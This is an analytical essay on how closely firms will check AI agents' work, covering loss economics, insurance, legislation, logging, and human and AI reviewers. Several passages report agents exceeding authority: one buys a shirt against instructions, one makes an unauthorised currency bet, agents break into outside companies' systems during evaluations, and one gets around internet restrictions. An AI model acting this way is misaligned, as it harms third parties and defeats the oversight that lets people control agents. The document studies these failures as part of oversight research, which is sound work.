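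AI agents are starting to take over the planning and negotiation too. In October 2025, a group of advertising technology companies launched the Ad Context Protocol, a common format that lets a buyer's agent ask a seller's agent for ad space in ordinary language. A marketer might tell the buyer's agent to find 10 million video views among people who like camping, for no more than $20 per thousand. The agent compares offers and places the order.

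This could make some checks easier than they were with auctions. An agent can record which offers it received, which it turned down and what reason it gave. A person can read that record, although the stated reason may not be the real one. As with auction logs, the advertiser still needs a contract that gives it access to the record, and separate evidence that the ads ran where the seller claimed.

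## The case that AI agents will be checked more closely

An advertiser that buys a worthless impression loses a third of a cent, unless the ad appears beside offensive content and the news covers it. An AI agent that can pay suppliers, promise refunds or delete files can cause losses far greater than the value of its task. Its mistakes also affect customers and business partners, who can complain or sue. Both are reasons to expect firms to check agents more closely than advertisers checked impressions. Better tools may also make the checks cheaper.

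### One mistake that outweighs the rest

An agent's ordinary mistakes might cost a firm an average of 5 cents per task. If each task also carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 million loss, such as a payment to a fraudster, that risk adds an average of $1 per task (0.000001 × $1,000,000), twenty times the cost of the ordinary mistakes.

The firm may see no sign of this risk for a long time, so a rare large loss can be as easy to ignore as a small one until it happens. At 50,000 tasks a month, the firm has a 55 percent chance of getting through a year without a single large loss. At 5,000 a month, the chance is 94 percent. After a few years without one, managers may decide that the agent is safe, but that is weak evidence. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a million, a firm needs about three million tasks without a large loss, which takes five years at 50,000 a month.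 The firm will probably have replaced the agent by then.

Random checks would rarely catch such a loss, because a sample of 1,000 tasks has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of including one. Checking every task would cost more than it saves, since a two-minute check that catches half of all mistakes, large and small, costs 67 cents per task and saves about 53 cents.

Checking is worthwhile for the few tasks that could go badly wrong. Suppose all the large losses come from one task in a thousand, such as the biggest payments. The firm then has 50 such tasks a month, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million. A check that catches half of the mistakes is worth $500 per task, and the half hour of a reviewer's time costs $10. Checking all 50 tasks would cost the firm $500 a month and prevent an average of $25,000 in losses, with the other 49,950 tasks left unchecked.

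The risk of disaster is a good reason to expect firms to check large payments, but not everyday refunds. It can lead to closer checks only if firms can tell which tasks are dangerous. That is easy for payments but harder for software, where changing one line can bring down a service.

### Courts and insurers

A customer who loses money through an agent's mistake has a firm to blame. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$800, rejecting the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal hears small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but a firm would be unwise to rely on the same argument. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites more serious lawsuits from 2025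 and 2026, over deaths and over AI systems that practised law without a licence.

The passenger complained because the mistake had cost him money. Lawsuits mostly reveal mistakes that hurt somebody outside the firm, and only when the victim has lost enough to sue. They won't reveal refunds the firm mistakenly paid to customers who weren't owed them.

Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a House Democrat's draft bill to help people harmed by AI sue the developers. One reason to make developers pay is that they can fix a fault for all their customers at once. But a firm that expects the developer to pay has less reason to do its own checks on the agent.

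Insurers pay for their customers' mistakes, so they have a reason to ask how a firm checks its AI agents. But many don't now know what they are covering. According to Trout and colleagues, most of the risk from agents falls under ordinary policies for cyber attacks, professional errors and general liability, without being named in the policy or included in the price. This "silent coverage" can make firms less careful, because a firm that checks nothing may pay the same premium as one that checks a lot. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses, which leaves firms to pay for those losses themselves.

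A few insurers now cover agents explicitly, after testing them. Catalini and colleagues mention a voice agent that ElevenLabs launched with insurance in February 2026, after a certification that included simulated attacks. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which was behind that certification, so he has an interest in the spread of such policies. His report recommends that insurers use test results to set premiums and encourage or require regular testing. It cites a good precedent in Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity.

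But insurance works best for losses that are hard to miss, such as electrical fires. The online shop described earlier, whose agent makes 1,500 mistakes a month at $10 each, might buy a policy with a $50,000 deductible. Each mistake is far below the deductible, so the insurer has little reason to look for them. Together they cost $180,000 a year, and the insurer would owe $130,000 if the policy treated them as one loss with a common cause. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies specify when to group losses this way. Even then, the shop could claim only for the mistakes it had found.

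### Records of what agents did

US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on July 21, 2026. The bill would generally require agents that act for users to record their actions in real time, according to *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have to identify or develop standards for those records and for verifying that a user had authorized the agent.

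The bill is mainly about agents that act for consumers, such as one that shops for its user. Biometric Update's *US Senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents* explains that an earlier draft dealt with access to platforms with more than 50 million US customers and was not a general AI law. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) adds that the draft would have made agents owe consumers fiduciary duties, meaning that they must act in the consumer's interest. Warner also wanted a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. These measures would probably not cover an agent that a company uses to match its own invoices. NIST's separate work on agent identity is more relevant to firms because it starts with agents inside organisations, but so far it has produced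 only a draft concept paper.

Luitel gives an example of how complete records can fail to settle a dispute. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The agent's provider has the instruction, the shop has the order and the payment company has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task. Advertisers had much the same problem when they tried to match logs from bidding platforms and exchanges.

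He proposes a signed record of the user's limits and a reference number attached to every request. The shop could then check the limits before taking the money. The bill doesn't expressly require such a chain of evidence. Google's Agent Payments Protocol provides parts of it, but doesn't specify who bears the loss or how long each company must keep its records.

Better records would make it cheaper to investigate a mistake someone has already noticed. They help less with small losses, because someone first has to decide to look for them, as Uber's experience with its own logs showed.

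### The guarantee gap

Firms can also avoid large losses by keeping the riskiest work away from agents. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantifying Trust* that rational users will probably give agents only low-stakes tasks if they can't limit what they might lose. Better training and testing can make failures rarer but can't rule them out, because the output of AI models is partly random. Users also often have to hand over money, passwords or code before anyone can verify the result.

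Lichtenberg (2026) covered the argument that April in a *Fortune* article, *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* He uses the researchers' term for the problem, the "guarantee gap", which is that AI safety techniques make success likely while users want a promise they can enforce. In his example, an agent is supposed to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars but misreads the instructions and loses the money on an unauthorised bet. He also reports that FINRA, which oversees US brokers, has warned them about agents that exceed their authority.

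Hua and colleagues propose to close the gap with contracts. For a report or a set of slides, a third party would hold the agent's fee until an evaluator accepted the work. When an agent needs the customer's money in advance, an underwriter could promise to repay any loss the policy covers. It would charge

premium = p × (1 − k) × M × (1 + λ)

where M is the money at stake, p the estimated chance of losing it, k the share that the agent's provider has put up as collateral, and λ the underwriter's mark-up. For $10,000, a 2 percent chance of failure, 25 percent collateral and a 20 percent mark-up, the premium is $180. If the provider halved its failure rate and the collateral stayed the same, the premium would fall to $90. Customers would see the agent's error rate as a price before they used it, which no advertiser could say about a website.

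The researchers tried the scheme in a simulation of 5,000 transactions. With no mark-up, it cut users' average losses by 61 percent, but the underwriter ran out of money. The underwriter stayed solvent with a mark-up of 100 percent, but fewer users bought cover and losses fell by only 24 percent. The researchers chose the failure rates to test the design and did not try to match real ones, so these figures are not forecasts. Three of the seven researchers work at companies developing such payment systems.

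For hidden losses, the more important limitation is that the simulation reveals the true result of every transaction. In practice, if an agent gets a poor exchange rate, an underwriter will pay for the loss only if somebody notices and reports it.

The guarantee gap is a plausible reason for firms to be careful about letting agents use their bank accounts. But if firms respond by giving agents only low-stakes work, agents will do the tasks where checking for a mistake is most likely to cost more than the mistake itself. Firms could avoid disasters and still lose a little money on every customer message.

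Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60 percent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI because they worried about errors. The survey doesn't show whether they checked the work they did give to AI.

### When a check takes ten seconds

People check more when checking is easy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviews five 2023 experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues on why people accept wrong answers from AI. Participants engaged more with an answer when checking it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. Explanations from the AI reduced mistaken trust only when they changed how people weighed that effort against those consequences. Telling people to be more careful is therefore unlikely to help much.

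Jarmak gives the example of an agent that rewrites the code for retrying a failed request. The agent may claim in writing that the new code won't overload the server, but a reviewer would have to trust that claim or study the code. A test that simulates a failure can show within seconds whether the retries stop.

Similar tools could make checking worthwhile for the online shop, where a two-minute check of a reply cost 67 cents and saved only 15. If the reviewer's screen showed the order, the refund rules and the reply side by side, the check might take ten seconds and cost less than 6 cents. It would then pay for itself even if the reviewer caught only one mistake in five.

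Another way to save effort is to have software monitor everything and pass only suspicious cases to people. In a 2025 study by Kale and colleagues that Jarmak cites, this caught about 15 percent more misbehaviour than spreading human attention over every case. Both methods had a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, at which a million harmless actions would produce 10,000 false alarms. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 333 hours and cost about $6,700.

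Most of the research predates agents that work for a long time and change many files, so the results may not carry over to them. People may also dislike the tools that work. In an experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca and colleagues made people stop and think before they could accept an AI's answer. People accepted fewer wrong answers but gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. A firm that chose its review software by user satisfaction could end up with the least useful kind.

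### AI that checks AI

An AI reviewer could check a reply for perhaps one cent. If it caught only 30 percent of the shop's mistakes, it would still save 9 cents per reply, so firms have good reason to use AI reviewers even if they miss many mistakes. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, an AI reviewer already checked most changes.

The main objection is that an AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the AI it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it marked their shared mistakes as correct and so overrated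 models weaker than itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models improve.

Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the problem, since some wrong answers tempt everyone and some answer keys contain mistakes. But even a moderate overlap in errors makes a second reviewer much less useful. Suppose the shop's 1,500 monthly mistakes go through two AI reviewers, each of which misses 40 percent. If they err independently, 240 mistakes get past both. If the second misses 80 percent of what the first missed, 480 get through. Either way, the shop sees two approvals for each of these replies and might take them as proof that the reply was right.

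A second review may catch more errors if a different model does it. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written, with 150 errors planted in them. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7 percent of the errors. One review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 still found only 56.7 percent. This pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer, not a different one. The study is small and has a single author.

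Mixing different kinds of AI reviewer may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with specialised "decision models" and found that the two kinds of judge tended to make the same mistakes.

Other failures are easier to fix, because they come from how a firm sets up the check. An AI reviewer that sees a reply but not the customer's order can't tell whether a refund was due. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), an AI judge flagged a faulty answer once it was given three passages needed to assess the answer. The wording of the request can matter too. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models, both well behind today's best, on work with 145 planted errors. The models found only a small fraction of the errors, but adding a one-sentence instruction to verify the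 content roughly doubled the number they found.

A firm can find out how much its AI reviewers miss by having people check some of the work they approved. Jarmak recommends including ordinary cases that no software has flagged, since some contain mistakes the software missed. Checking a random sample of 1,000 replies would cost the shop about $670, as much as checking the sample of ad placements, and $15,000 a month is at stake.

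### How much firms check now

Surveys suggest that firms vary widely in how much AI output they check. In a McKinsey survey published in March 2025, 27 percent of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said employees reviewed everything it produced before use. About as many said employees checked a fifth of it or less. The question covered AI-generated content in general, such as chatbot replies and marketing images, so the answers are only a rough guide to how firms treat agents.

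Newer surveys cover agents but don't count reviews. Trout and colleagues cite one in which only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. In another, nearly half of the underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their clients managed AI risk adequately. The two groups answered different questions, so both could be right. But insurers that overestimate their clients' controls will not demand better ones.

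The most detailed field data are for software. According to a report that Jarmak cites, coding agents at the payment company Stripe produce more than 1,300 changes a week, which people still have to approve. She points out that this figure doesn't measure how closely anyone reads the changes. At the company in He and colleagues' study, human review fell behind as output grew, which is evidence against the idea that firms will check agents more closely.

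AI developers have shown that they will act when an agent does obvious harm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. Anthropic suspended some evaluations and riskier training after its models got into the systems of outside organisations. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models again in September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Both companies slowed their own work while racing each other, which is evidence against the view that competition always overrides caution.

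But the break-ins had victims outside the two companies. The company that OpenAI's agents attacked disclosed the incident before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. When a firm's agent accepts a $12 overcharge from a supplier, the only victim is the firm, and the supplier is unlikely to report it.
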